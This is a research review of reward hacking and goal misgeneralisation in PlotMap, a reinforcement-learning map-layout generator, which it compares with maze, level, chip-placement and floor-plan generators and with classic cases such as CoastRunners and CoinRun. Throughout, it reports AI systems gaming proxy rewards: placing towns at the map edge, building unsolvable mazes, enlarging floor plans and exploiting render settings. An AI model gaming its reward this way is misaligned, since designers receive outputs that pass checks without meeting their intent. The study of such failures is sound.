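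A travel test favours towns near the water, which the line check doesn't. On the invented map, the round lake adds about 0.8 units to the walk between the edge towns and 1.7 units to the walk between towns half a unit from the shore. The inlet adds 2 units, lengthening a walk from 0.1 units to 2.1, a factor of 21. A reward based on this ratio would push an agent towards ditches and away from open water. The test also depends on how people travel. A bridge makes the walk direct and a boat may make the lake the quickest route, but in both cases the lake still lies between the towns.

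Requiring all the conditions at once closes some of these loopholes but also rejects more layouts that a designer would accept. For example, if a round lake is the only obstacle, no two towns on its shore can pass with a travel factor of two.

A finite list of conditions can still exclude every failure its author has thought of. If the lakes on a set of maps are all fairly round, a few conditions with sensible thresholds might match a designer's judgment nearly every time. New shapes are harder to plan for. Majic and colleagues had worked out 23 ways to arrange three simple shapes before they turned to the Melbourne campus. The buildings there showed 13 kinds of arrangement, and five of those were not among the 23. The researchers warn that the full set of arrangements may have no limit.

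A longer list also wouldn't supply the purpose of the sentence. The designer might give the program the same constraint, "a lake separates the two towns", for two different stories. If the heroes need a boat to reach the other town, a dry road between the tips of a horseshoe lake ruins the plot. If the story is about two fishing towns that quarrel over the catch, the road does no harm, but both towns need a harbour.

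## Was it reward hacking or a habit learned from lopsided data?

Wang and colleagues give two explanations for the movement towards the edge. In the first version of their paper they call it "a form of reward hacking", which implies a fault in the formula that scored the layouts. In the 2024 version they list it among several unexpected behaviours and blame an imbalanced dataset, which they had also mentioned in the first version. Both explanations can be true, but they require different fixes. A better mix of training tasks doesn't correct a faulty formula, and a habit learned from the old mix may persist after the formula is improved.

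### The imbalance

The 10,000 tasks contain 54,801 constraints by Wang and colleagues' count, or about 5.5 per task. Nearly half are "across" constraints.

| Type of constraint | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two places across a biome from each other | 24,895 | 45.4% |
| One place north, south, east or west of another | 11,043 | 20.2% |
| A place outside a biome | 5,090 | 9.3% |
| Two places away from each other | 4,215 | 7.7% |
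| A place close to a biome | 2,362 | 4.3% |
| A place inside a biome | 1,117 | 2.0% |
| A place between two others | 416 | 0.8% |
| Two places close to each other | 103 | 0.2% |
| All other types | 5,560 | 10.1% |

The imbalance arises because the generating program samples its constraints from those that are true of a random layout. Each pair of places allows one "close to each other" constraint but up to nine "across" constraints, one for each biome. "Across" constraints outnumber "close" ones by 242 to 1, and this difference in possible constraints explains a factor of nine at most. If the program samples evenly, the remaining factor of about 27 must come from how often each kind of constraint is true. Places scattered at random are rarely close together, while the line between them often crosses a given biome.

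The loose check therefore helped create the imbalance. On the invented map with the round lake, a little over a third of random pairs of towns on dry land have the lake between them. If the check also required both towns to be within half a unit of the water, only about one pair in 200 would pass, and the program would have far fewer "across" constraints to sample.

A mix like this could easily teach an agent to move places outward. More than half of the constraints require two places to be apart or to have a biome between them. Outward movement mostly preserves compass directions, because places that all move away from the centre in proportion keep their directions from one another. The constraints that most clearly pull places together or towards a particular spot (being near a place or biome, inside a biome, or between two places) make up only 7.3%. If every task had five or six constraints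 drawn at these rates, only about 4% of tasks would have no "across" constraint.

Wang and colleagues also report that the agent tends to fail at rare types of constraint, such as those requiring two places to be close together. One would expect this from an agent that learned mainly to spread places out.

### A test for hackable rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines when a proxy reward can be hacked. One of its examples is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy rewards only a clean attic, the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. This can't happen if the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, because the robot then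 never gets more reward for cleaning fewer rooms.

The definition compares the proxy with a true reward, which stands for what the designer wants. Let J_proxy(π) be the average total proxy reward that policy π earns, and J_true(π) its average total true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that:

- J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′), and
- J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Two policies that score the same on either reward don't meet the definition, however much they differ on the other.

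In a small example with invented numbers, a task has one constraint, that a lake lies between two towns, and each episode counts as a single finished layout. A layout that passes the check earns +1, as in PlotMap. A layout that fails has a satisfaction score of 0.5 and so earns −0.5. The designer values a passing layout at 1 if the towns are on the shore and at 0.2 if they are at the edge of the map, and a failing layout at 0. A "shore" policy aims to place the towns on opposite shores, and an "edge" policy sends both towns to the edge of the map.

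| Agent's skill | Policy | Layouts that pass | Average proxy reward | Average value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds the lake | Shore | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always finds the lake | Edge | 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Often misses the lake | Shore | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Often misses the lake | Edge | 70% | 0.55 | 0.14 |

An agent that always finds the lake earns the same reward from both policies, so the reward gives it no reason to choose or avoid the edge. For an agent that often misses the lake, switching from the shore policy to the edge policy raises the proxy reward by 0.30 but lowers the value to the designer by 0.36, which makes the proxy hackable.

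Speed can also break a tie in favor of the edge policy. Suppose both policies always succeed and the satisfaction score stays at 0.5 until they do. If the edge policy passes the check on step 20 and the shore policy passes on step 40, because it has to take one town around the lake, PlotMap's formula and discount give the edge policy a total of about −7.9 and the shore policy about −15.5.

PlotMap's agent did only slightly better than random movement on the full set of tasks, so it probably resembled the agent that often misses the lake. But Wang and colleagues did not train a shore policy for comparison, so nobody knows whether PlotMap's agent earned more reward at the edge.

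### Hackable in theory, hacked in practice

It is much easier to settle whether PlotMap's check is hackable at all. Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is almost always hackable if the agent may use any policy, including ones that act partly at random. The exceptions are a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does and the trivial case where either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value.

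The tie in the table shows why exceptions are so rare. A very slight loss of reliability in the shore policy is enough to give the edge policy the higher proxy reward. If the agent that always finds the lake has a shore policy that fails once in 100 attempts, that policy's average proxy reward drops to 0.985, below the edge policy's 1.00, even though its value to the designer is still 0.99, against 0.20 for the edge policy.

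Any check that ignores the shore is therefore hackable, but so is nearly every other proxy a programmer could write. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and they note that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose defining reward hacking by what the trained policy does. A reasonable proxy has to correlate with the true reward under a base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes under ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed in the simulator blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

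Random town placement is a natural base for PlotMap. Suppose a designer accepts only layouts that pass the line check and have both towns within half a unit of the shore. On the invented map, the correlation between passing the check and being accepted is about 0.09. It is positive because every accepted layout passes, but weak because the designer accepts only about one in 80 passing layouts.

Whether the edge policy counts as reward hacking then depends on how the designer rates the other layouts. Random placement succeeds about 0.5% of the time and the edge policy never does, so if the other layouts are all worthless, the edge policy counts as reward hacking by a tiny margin. If the designer instead gives 0.2 to any other layout with the lake between the towns, random placement averages about 0.08. Towns at random points on opposite edges average about 0.13, because the lake lies between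 them more often. The edge policy then improves on random placement and doesn't count as reward hacking, even though its layouts are still poor.

### A habit carried into new situations

In the test without constraints, the agent still moved places outward, and reward hacking is a poor description of this behavior. With no constraints to satisfy, every layout is equally good, so moving a town gains nothing. For an empty list of constraints, the reward formula either gives +1 at once or has no defined average. The agent must have learned the tendency during training.

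In a related failure called goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with the video game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). During training, the coin that brought the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. They also made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The agent therefore seems to have learned to move right rather than to reach the coin or the wall.

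The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent received it only for the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming, in which the feedback is wrong. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is correct but incomplete, so it fits more than one goal and the system may learn the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues also distinguish the two by the agent's score on the reward, which is high if the agent is exploiting a faulty reward and low if it is misgeneralising.

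By this diagnostic, an agent that passes the lake check by placing two towns at the edge of the map is gaming the specification, because it gets the full reward for a layout the designer didn't want. An agent that moves two places apart when they should be close correctly gets a low reward, so that failure looks more like misgeneralisation or lack of skill. The diagnostic can't classify the unconstrained test, where no layout scores badly.

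However, two of Shah and colleagues' examples come close to that test. In one, they gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues, each about an expression with two unknowns, in which the model asked for both values before answering. When they asked for 6 + 2, Gopher first asked "What's 6?" It had picked up the habit of asking a question, and none of the samples showed how to handle an expression without unknowns.

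The other example is a grid game in which an agent collects apples, avoids monsters and can pick up shields for protection. An agent trained in episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around. In longer games it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so it gathered fewer apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

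PlotMap's training had a similar gap, since the agent never had to act on a finished layout. This gap may explain why the agent kept moving places after success, and it could also explain why it moved them when there were no constraints, though this is an inference from the training procedure.

It is hard to call any of this goal misgeneralisation, because Shah and colleagues require that the system can achieve the intended goal in the new situation, or can learn to with a little tuning. Leaving places where they are is easy, but the agent often couldn't find a lake and put a town on either side of it, even on its training tasks. Many of its failures with lakes are therefore probably failures of ability.

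It is also unclear whether the agent had a goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish behaviour directed at a goal from a fixed pattern of movement. On an open map, an agent whose goal is to put places at the edge looks the same as one that pushes everything outward by reflex. A test like the permeable wall could help tell them apart. If researchers extended the map beyond its old border, places that stopped there would suggest that the agent was aiming for the edge, while places that kept going would suggest that it preferred a direction. Until someone tries this, "habit" is a safer word than "goal".

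### How rare is too rare?

The CoinRun agent improved greatly when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested what proportion of such examples is enough. In one of their environments, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in at least about 10% of the training mazes. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10%, while one with cheese and a dish needed only about 1%.

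The researchers prove that rare examples can fail to correct an agent's habit. Suppose the most reward an agent can earn in a maze is 1, and the corner is the wrong place in a fraction α of the mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, it can stop at this one when α is no larger than ε.

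At most about 1% of PlotMap's tasks can contain a constraint that two places be close to each other. That is at or below the proportions that worked for the mouse, although the settings are too different for a direct comparison. A larger share of such tasks would probably weaken the habit of moving places apart.

It would help much less with the lake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the rare situations, so the agent loses reward when it pursues the wrong goal. In PlotMap, an extra task with a lake would not penalize the agent this way, because the check gives the same score to towns on the shore and towns at the edge.

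### The same check without the training

PlotMap's other method, CMA-ES, uses the same satisfaction scores but doesn't train on a set of tasks, so it can help to separate the effect of the check from the effect of the data. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains how the search works. A layout of ten places is a list of 20 coordinates, and the search draws a batch of candidate layouts from a normal distribution:

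*x* = *m* + *σ* · N(0, *C*)

Here *m* is the centre of the search, *σ* is the overall step size, and *C* is a matrix describing the shape of the spread around the centre. The program ranks the candidates by score and moves *m* to a weighted average of the best ones. It then adjusts *σ* and *C* so that the next batch spreads further in directions that have recently brought improvement. The search uses no information about the problem except the scores. In the variant that Wang and colleagues used, the search restarts with twice as many candidates whenever it stalls.

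They tested it with 10, 30 and 60 places and with 30, 60 and 90 constraints, on 1,000 tasks for each combination. With ten places it quickly found nearly perfect layouts, even as the number of constraints grew. More places required more attempts, and a run of 20,000 evaluations took two to five minutes. These results measure how well the layouts satisfied the constraints overall, so they aren't comparable with the agent's success rates, which count only layouts that satisfy every constraint. Still, the agent struggled on tasks with ten constraints or fewer.

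CMA-ES starts every search from scratch, so a surplus of "across" constraints in earlier tasks can't bias it. Wang and colleagues confirm that the imbalance doesn't affect its behaviour. But they warn that CMA-ES can still produce undesirable maps, because a designer may understand a constraint differently from how the program checks it. Evolutionary methods have a long record of this problem. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, has a category for cases in which the scoring formula rewarded something other than what the experimenter intended.

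The search could disappoint a designer even without favouring the edge. On the invented map, a method that stopped at a random layout that passed the check would put both towns near the shore only about once in 80 attempts. The other layouts would have at least one town inland and would still get full marks.

Wang and colleagues don't report how far from the edge CMA-ES puts places. Measuring that would be an easy first test. If CMA-ES put towns at the edge as often as the agent did on the same tasks, the check and the geometry of the maps would be enough to explain the edge layouts. If CMA-ES put them there much less often, the agent's training would be the more likely cause.

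### Separating the check from the data

The check gave edge layouts full marks, and no change in the mix of tasks would alter that. "Reward hacking" is therefore a fair name for the lake layouts that passed from the edge, at least in the broad sense of gaining reward through a flaw in the formula. It is less clear why the agent went all the way to the edge when a layout closer in would also have passed. The surplus of "across" constraints, the agent's difficulty in finding biomes and the higher chance of success with long lines could all have contributed. The data and the rule that ended episodes at the first success better explain the movement without constraints and the trouble with closeness.

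One experiment would train four agents, one for each combination of task mix (original or balanced) and check (the original or one that also requires both towns to be near the shore). The researchers would have to set the mix by hand, because the stricter check would otherwise change it. They could then measure each agent's average distance from the border, both with a lake constraint and with no constraints. If balanced data stopped the movement when there were no constraints but still left the towns far from the lake when there was a lake constraint, the data would explain the habit and the check would explain the bad layouts. If the movement continued with balanced data and the original check, the advantage of long lines would be a more likely cause.

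The shore requirement could also make the task too hard for an agent that can't find the lake. Training on a single task avoids this problem, since the agent with coded constraints solved its one task every time. A single task with one lake constraint also removes the surplus of "across" constraints from other tasks. If the agent still went to the edge when it could reliably pass the check from nearer the lake, that surplus could not be the reason.

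Designers would have to judge how bad the edge layouts are, since none of these experiments would measure that. They would rate layouts from the agent, CMA-ES and random placement, mixed with some that have both towns on the shore, without knowing the source of each. If they rated the agent's layouts below the random ones, the case would also meet Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition of reward hacking.

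## Do other layout generators meet their targets in ways designers reject?

Some do. Researchers have seen level generators build mazes with no route to the goal, and one floor-plan generator raised its score by enlarging the homes it drew. In other cases, researchers only warn that a generator could exploit their measure, or find that a good score predicts little about the finished product.

### Game levels built tile by tile

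PlotMap's agent is similar to the one in *PCGRL*, short for procedural content generation via reinforcement learning (Khalifa, Bontrager and colleagues, 2020). The PCGRL agent starts with a grid of random tiles and changes at most one tile per step. It earns a reward for a change that brings the level closer to its goal and a penalty for one that moves it further away. The episode ends when the level meets the goal or the agent runs out of allowed changes.

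The researchers set three goals:

- **Maze.** All open tiles must connect, and the longest route (the shortest path between the two tiles that are farthest apart) must grow by at least 20 steps.
- **Zelda.** The dungeon must have exactly one player, one key and one door. The player must need at least 16 steps to fetch the key and reach the door, and every enemy must start more than three tiles away from the player.
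- **Sokoban.** In this puzzle the player pushes crates onto targets. The level must have one player and as many crates as targets, and a solving program must find a solution of at least 18 steps.

An agent that made random changes in PCGRL never reached any of these goals, whereas random movement in PlotMap met all the constraints in about a third of attempts. Success in PCGRL is therefore much stronger evidence of learning.

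Khalifa and colleagues also wanted variety, which none of these goals measures, and they warn that a badly chosen goal could destroy it. If the goal for a 10 by 10 maze were a path of 54 steps, which they give as the longest possible, the agent would learn to produce only the maps that reach this length. Their figure is slightly too low, since a corridor that winds left and right through the top six rows and then up and down through the bottom four has 57 steps, but the warning applies whatever the true maximum is. The score would not reflect the repetition, because each copy of the same maze would earn full marks.

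The researchers foresaw this weakness and didn't train an agent on that goal. They chose goals that many levels can meet, and they let the agent change only 20% of the tiles during training. An agent that can redraw the whole grid can ignore the starting level and may converge on a single best design. With the 20% limit, it has to keep most of the starting tiles, so different starting levels lead to different results.

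When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cap on tile changes after training, the agents still changed only 16% to 30% of the tiles in mazes, 22% to 39% in Zelda levels and 25% to 27% in Sokoban levels. The researchers take this as proof that the agents respond to the starting level. It is good evidence, but each training episode ended as soon as the level met its goal, so the agents never practised making more changes than they needed.

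Most of the Sokoban agents' puzzles were too easy, taking fewer than 18 steps to solve. These puzzles missed the stated goal, so they aren't examples of specification gaming. The way the reward function checks solvability may still have contributed. To save time, its solver stops after examining about 5,000 positions, so it can confirm solutions only for fairly simple puzzles. A good, difficult puzzle could therefore be scored as unsolvable. Khalifa and colleagues suggest using a more powerful solver and training for longer.

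In the maze task, the researchers tried three ways of choosing the next tile: the program picked it, the agent moved a cursor to it, or the agent could pick any tile on the map. All three kinds of agent met the goal about equally often, but their mazes looked clearly different, so the score would not help a designer who liked only one of the styles.

### A playability check that most human-made levels fail

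*Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (Bhaumik, Togelius and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to build levels for Lode Runner, a 1983 game in which the player collects gold and avoids enemies. The player can climb ladders, cross ropes and dig holes in brick floors to open a path or trap an enemy. A second algorithm limited which tile patterns the agents could place.

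The goal was to generate levels that a player can finish, and the proxy is the share of gold pieces that a search program can reach from the player's starting position. The program leaves out digging and enemy movement to keep the check fast. It also doesn't account for the order in which the player collects the gold, although the wrong order makes some of the original levels impossible to finish.

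Only 22.67% of the original, human-made levels pass this check. Players can presumably finish all of them, so the check wrongly rejects more than three quarters. Bhaumik and colleagues expect their agent to avoid patterns that require digging, since it gets no reward for gold behind them. Such a generator could get an excellent score while leaving out one of the game's main kinds of puzzle. This too is a prediction, because the researchers did not compare how many digging puzzles the generated and original levels contain.

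The check can also wrongly pass a level that is impossible to complete, for example because an enemy blocks the only ladder or because taking one piece of gold traps the player. Bhaumik and colleagues therefore call their measure "perceived playability".

They did observe a loss of another quality, visual style. PCGRL without the pattern limits made playable levels 15% of the time, but the levels looked messy. The pattern algorithm without a trained agent made attractive levels, but fewer than 2% were playable. In a survey of 18 people who compared pictures of levels from the different methods, PCGRL on its own came out ahead on only one question, about repetitive patterns.

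The participants also failed to notice that PCGRL's levels were playable more often than the pattern algorithm's. They saw only still pictures of the levels, so they probably judged playability by neatness. Human raters can therefore miss faults that a simple program can detect. This would matter less for PlotMap's lake constraint, because anyone looking at the map can see whether two towns are on the shore.

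### Generators rewarded for difficulty

Some generators make levels to train another agent, which needs levels that are hard but possible. An obvious approach is to reward the generator when that agent fails.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) tested a maze generator whose reward was the negative of the learner's reward. The generator placed the learner, a goal and then walls on a grid, and it built mazes whose walls blocked the learner from the goal. The learner can't get any reward in such a maze, so the generator gets its best possible score, but the learner learns nothing.

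The same thing happened with a simulated one-legged robot, where the generator applied forces to the robot's joints while the robot tried to hop. The researchers limited these forces at first. Once they removed the limits, the generator drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. Both results are observed exploitation, because the generators did what the reward favoured and produced training tasks that no one wanted.

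To prevent this, Dennis and colleagues added a second learner, the antagonist, which plays the same levels as the original learner, the protagonist. The generator's reward is the difference between their results, called regret:

regret = *U*(antagonist) − *U*(protagonist)

*U* is the total reward that a learner earns in the level. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and failing is worth 0:

- If walls block the goal, both learners get 0 and the regret is 0.
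- If the maze is so easy that both learners solve it, both get 1 and the regret is again 0.
- If only the antagonist solves the maze, the regret is 1.

The generator can therefore earn a reward only from a maze that at least one learner can solve. If quick solutions also earn a bonus, the best maze for the generator is the easiest one that the protagonist still fails, because the antagonist solves it fastest. As the protagonist improves, the generator has to make harder mazes.

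Dennis and colleagues then tested the learners on unseen mazes designed by humans. In the Labyrinth maze, learners trained with regret succeeded in 40% of attempts, those trained against the failure-seeking generator in 10%, and those trained on random mazes in none. In another maze, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%, respectively. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, ten by each of five trained learners, so the percentages are uncertain.

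Regret is a proxy for a useful level, and the program can only estimate it. Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average, which can make two equally skilled learners look different. For example, if both succeed half the time and the antagonist gets four attempts, at least one of those attempts succeeds about 94% of the time. The estimated regret then averages about 0.44, although neither learner is better. A generator could in principle earn this reward by making mazes where success depends mostly on luck.

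Later work found other weaknesses. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), a regret-based generator with a budget of 25 wall blocks used fewer and fewer of them, until its mazes were extremely sparse. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) selected high-regret levels from randomly generated ones instead of training a generator to build them, and its learners did better on new mazes. Rewarding regret removed the incentive to build unsolvable mazes, but it didn't ensure that the mazes were varied or interesting.

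*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Procedural Content Generation* (Gisslén, Eakins and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar exploit in a platform game at Electronic Arts. The generator places one platform at a time, and a second agent, the solver, has to jump from each to the next. A control setting from 1 (easy) to −1 (hard) determines how the solver's failures affect the generator's reward.

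At the hardest setting, a generator paired with a solver that had stopped learning converged on impossible tracks, where the solver kept jumping into gaps it could not cross. When the solver continued to learn, it stopped attempting such jumps, and the generator switched to difficult but possible jumps, which the solver would still attempt and sometimes miss. The generator's rules were the same in both cases, so whether it could exploit them depended on whether the solver could adapt.

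With the learning solver, the setting had these effects:

| Setting | Solver's success rate | Average distance between platforms | Average platform size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 97% | 6.73 m | 5.95 m |
| 0 | 88% | 7.15 m | 5.42 m |
| −1 (hard) | 69% | 7.46 m | 4.01 m |

The program allows platforms between 4 and 6 metres wide, so at the hardest setting the generator almost always chose the smallest size. As with PlotMap's facilities, which moved to the edge of the map, training pushed a value to the limit of its range. But small platforms were an acceptable way to make this game harder, and a designer who disliked them could raise the minimum size.

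The difficulty setting also affected another solver, which had trained on tracks made by fixed rules. It succeeded in 78% of attempts at the easiest setting and 5% at the hardest. Gisslén and colleagues nevertheless call this kind of difficulty "one-dimensional", because different players find different things hard. In their racing game, the generator tended to build bends that sloped outwards, so a car entering too fast slid off the road.

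### Chip placement, where researchers can check the outcome

Placing parts on a computer chip is similar to placing towns on a map. A program gives coordinates to large components called macros, such as memory blocks, and other software then fits thousands of smaller components, called standard cells, around them. Engineers want the finished chip to be fast, small and power-efficient.

Measuring these qualities for one placement takes several hours, and a reinforcement-learning agent needs thousands of examples. *On Joint Learning for Solving Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2021) gives this as the reason for using a proxy, and its reward is typical:

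*R* = −wirelength − *λ* × congestion

Congestion is an estimate of how crowded the wires will be, and *λ* sets its weight. Wirelength is also an estimate. For each group of points that must be connected, the program adds the width and height of the smallest rectangle that contains them. A rectangle 3 units wide and 5 units high gives an estimate of 8, whatever route the wire eventually takes.

Results from an influential early Google system suggest that shorter wires do not always make a faster chip. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares the system's trained agent with human experts and with a conventional program called RePlAce. On one block of a chip, RePlAce's layout used less wire than the agent's, 18.84 metres compared with 20.80. But the slowest signal in RePlAce's layout missed its deadline by 193 picoseconds, compared with 11 in the agent's.

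Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, tested the proxies more systematically. They collected 20 circuits, ran six placement methods on them, and took each result through the rest of the design process with the open-source tool OpenROAD. The table shows their results for macros. Each column is scaled so that OpenROAD's own placement is 1, and lower is better. Total lateness adds up the amounts by which signals miss their deadlines.

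| Method | Macro wirelength (proxy) | Final wirelength | Power | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.647 | 1.099 | 1.015 | 0.995 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.681 | 1.024 | 1.015 | 1.355 |
| AutoDMP | 0.698 | 0.950 | 1.013 | 1.540 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.836 | 1.097 | 1.062 | 1.311 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.857 | 1.059 | 1.015 | 1.025 |
| MaskPlace | 1.681 | 1.148 | 1.051 | 0.978 |

WireMask-EA reduced the macro wirelength by 35%, but its finished chips had 10% more wire than OpenROAD's. MaskPlace had by far the worst macro wirelength but the least total lateness. Only eight of the 20 circuits contain macros, so these averages come from a small sample. Still, macro wirelength does not seem to reliably predict the quality of the finished chip.

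Macro wirelength, the proxy, leaves out the standard cells and correlates only weakly with the length of wire in the finished chip. An estimate that includes the cells predicts that length very well, but the final length itself correlates only weakly with timing. On a processor design called ariane133, AutoDMP's layout used 17% less wire than OpenROAD's, but its total lateness was more than three times as high. Wang, Geng and colleagues explain that the design software had added fewer buffers, components that help signals arrive on time, which saved space and power but left the timing worse. Reducing total wirelength also doesn't help much if the few connections that determine the chip's speed are still slow.

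A more accurate proxy usually takes longer to compute. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) still treats macro wirelength as an important measure, partly because the fuller estimate requires placing all the standard cells first. It warns that both estimates may fail to reflect the final chip accurately.

Only two of the six methods, MaskPlace and ChiPFormer, use reinforcement learning. The others search for good placements directly, as CMA-ES does in PlotMap, so the mismatch isn't limited to trained agents. The comparison shows that a placement can improve the proxy while making the chip worse, which makes the proxy hackable as Skalse and colleagues define it. It doesn't show that any agent's chips got worse as it trained.

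### Rooms and floor plans

*Rethinking Floorplan Generation with Space Syntax* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to a direct demonstration. The researchers wanted homes in which the living room is easy to reach from everywhere else, but existing generators sometimes made a bathroom the most accessible room. Their program turns each plan into a network of connected spaces and gives every room an integration score, which is higher when the room is fewer steps from the others. The reward is the living room's score minus the highest score of any other room.

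Jiang and colleagues used this reward to further train HouseDiffusion, an existing generator trained on real floor plans. The generator learned a shortcut of making the plans larger. The researchers report that excessive expansion could increase the living room's lead while spoiling the geometry. The larger rooms may have gained connections by overlapping more doors, since these plans had more missing or unwanted connections than those from a later version with a limit on area.

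The researchers measured the damage with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower the more alike they are. HouseDiffusion scored between about 7.5 and 8.6 before the new training, depending on the test. Training with the living-room reward alone raised the distance to 19.55. When the researchers added a penalty for plans with an unusually large total area, the distance fell to 8.91.

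The penalty barely changed the intended improvement. The living room's lead in generated homes differed from its lead in real homes by 0.286 without the penalty and 0.289 with it. Most of the expansion that the reward had encouraged was therefore unnecessary for reaching the goal.

Jiang and colleagues also asked two outsiders to compare plans from before and after training with a stronger penalty. Among pairs where they had a preference, a real-estate designer preferred the plan from after training in 34 of 41, and an architecture student in 28 of 42. Neither rated the oversized plans, so the evidence against those comes from the image comparison.

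Lara, Milios and colleagues, by contrast, only anticipate this problem. In *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), they trained a language model to write floor plans as lists of coordinates. The reward is the average of two scores, one for connecting the rooms as requested and one for matching the requested total area. A plan with overlapping rooms gets a reward of 0. The researchers call these checks "necessary but not sufficient" because they don't cover daylight, escape routes, accessibility or building codes.

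They report no plans that exploited these gaps. Forty volunteers compared generated plans with real ones, and the average score was 0.028 on a scale from −1 (real plan preferred) to 1 (generated plan preferred). But none of the volunteers had experience designing floor plans, so they could easily have overlooked a missing escape route. The model was trained on many real plans before it received any reward, which probably kept its designs fairly conventional.

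The reward measured total area but not the size of each room, and room sizes became slightly less accurate. Their average error rose from 8–10% to 10–12%, with an increase in all four tests, each with 1,000 plans. Lara and colleagues consider the accuracy preserved, which is reasonable for such a small change.

*PolyLayout* (2026) reports that, among the room-furnishing systems it compared, LayoutVLM placed the highest share of requested objects, 98.9%, but had the lowest plausibility rating, 2.49 on a scale from 1 to 4. Its objects often collided or were placed without regard for how people use them. The paper's own method placed slightly fewer objects, 97.3%, and was rated 2.74. Another AI model gave these ratings, so they are proxies too. The comparison also doesn't show an agent learning to exploit a reward.

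A broad rating doesn't necessarily make a good reward either. *Direct Numerical Layout Generation for 3D Indoor Scene Synthesis via Spatial Reasoning* (2025) tested a reward in which a model that interprets images gave each room layout one overall score. This worked better than no reward but was not enough to teach physically realistic layouts. *iARCS* (2026) instead has a language model write specific geometric checks for each request.

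An agent can also exploit the way a program measures its output. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) describes a model that writes code for pictures and earns a reward based on the rendered result. At first, the model's code also set the size at which the pictures were rendered for scoring. The model learned to exploit this control without improving the pictures, so the researchers fixed the size in advance.

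### How these cases differ from PlotMap

All these measures left out something the designers cared about, but the omission didn't always do much harm. It did the most when sacrificing the missing quality directly raised the score. A maze with an unreachable goal is the best possible result for a generator rewarded when the maze isn't solved, and a larger home could increase the living room's lead. In PlotMap, a place at the map's edge scores no higher than one on the shore, and the edge can help the agent only indirectly. We therefore can't infer from the maze results how strongly PlotMap's reward favoured the edge.

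PlotMap's agent also has fewer ways to exploit its reward. It can only move places, so it can't drain the lake or make the task impossible. The maze generators can put walls anywhere, and the floor-plan generators can reshape every room.

The Lode Runner check errs mostly by rejecting good levels, while PlotMap's lake check errs by accepting bad layouts. Rejecting good levels narrows the range of designs, which may be hard to notice because every level that passes can look fine. PlotMap's bad layouts are easier to spot because the towns are visibly far from the water.

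The floor-plan and chip researchers could estimate how much they lost by using proxies because they had a second measure that the reward didn't include. PlotMap has no such measure, but one would be easy to add. During training, the program could record how far each town in a lake constraint is from the water, without using that distance in the reward. If the success rate and the distance rose together, the agent would be passing the check more often while its layouts moved further from what designers usually mean.

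## How does the map case compare with reward hacking in other AI systems?

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early case of reward hacking, in which an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners never finished its race. Players are meant to complete the course quickly and ahead of their rivals, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the way. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would still reflect how well a player raced.

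The boat-racing agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. No normal run of the course could earn as much as the loop, so better training would only have made the agent more likely to stay in the lagoon. PlotMap's lake check, by contrast, never gives the edge a higher score than the shore.

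### From a catalogue to an experiment

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming. They trace the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Other agents exploited errors in a simulator. One simulated robot, meant to learn to walk, hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

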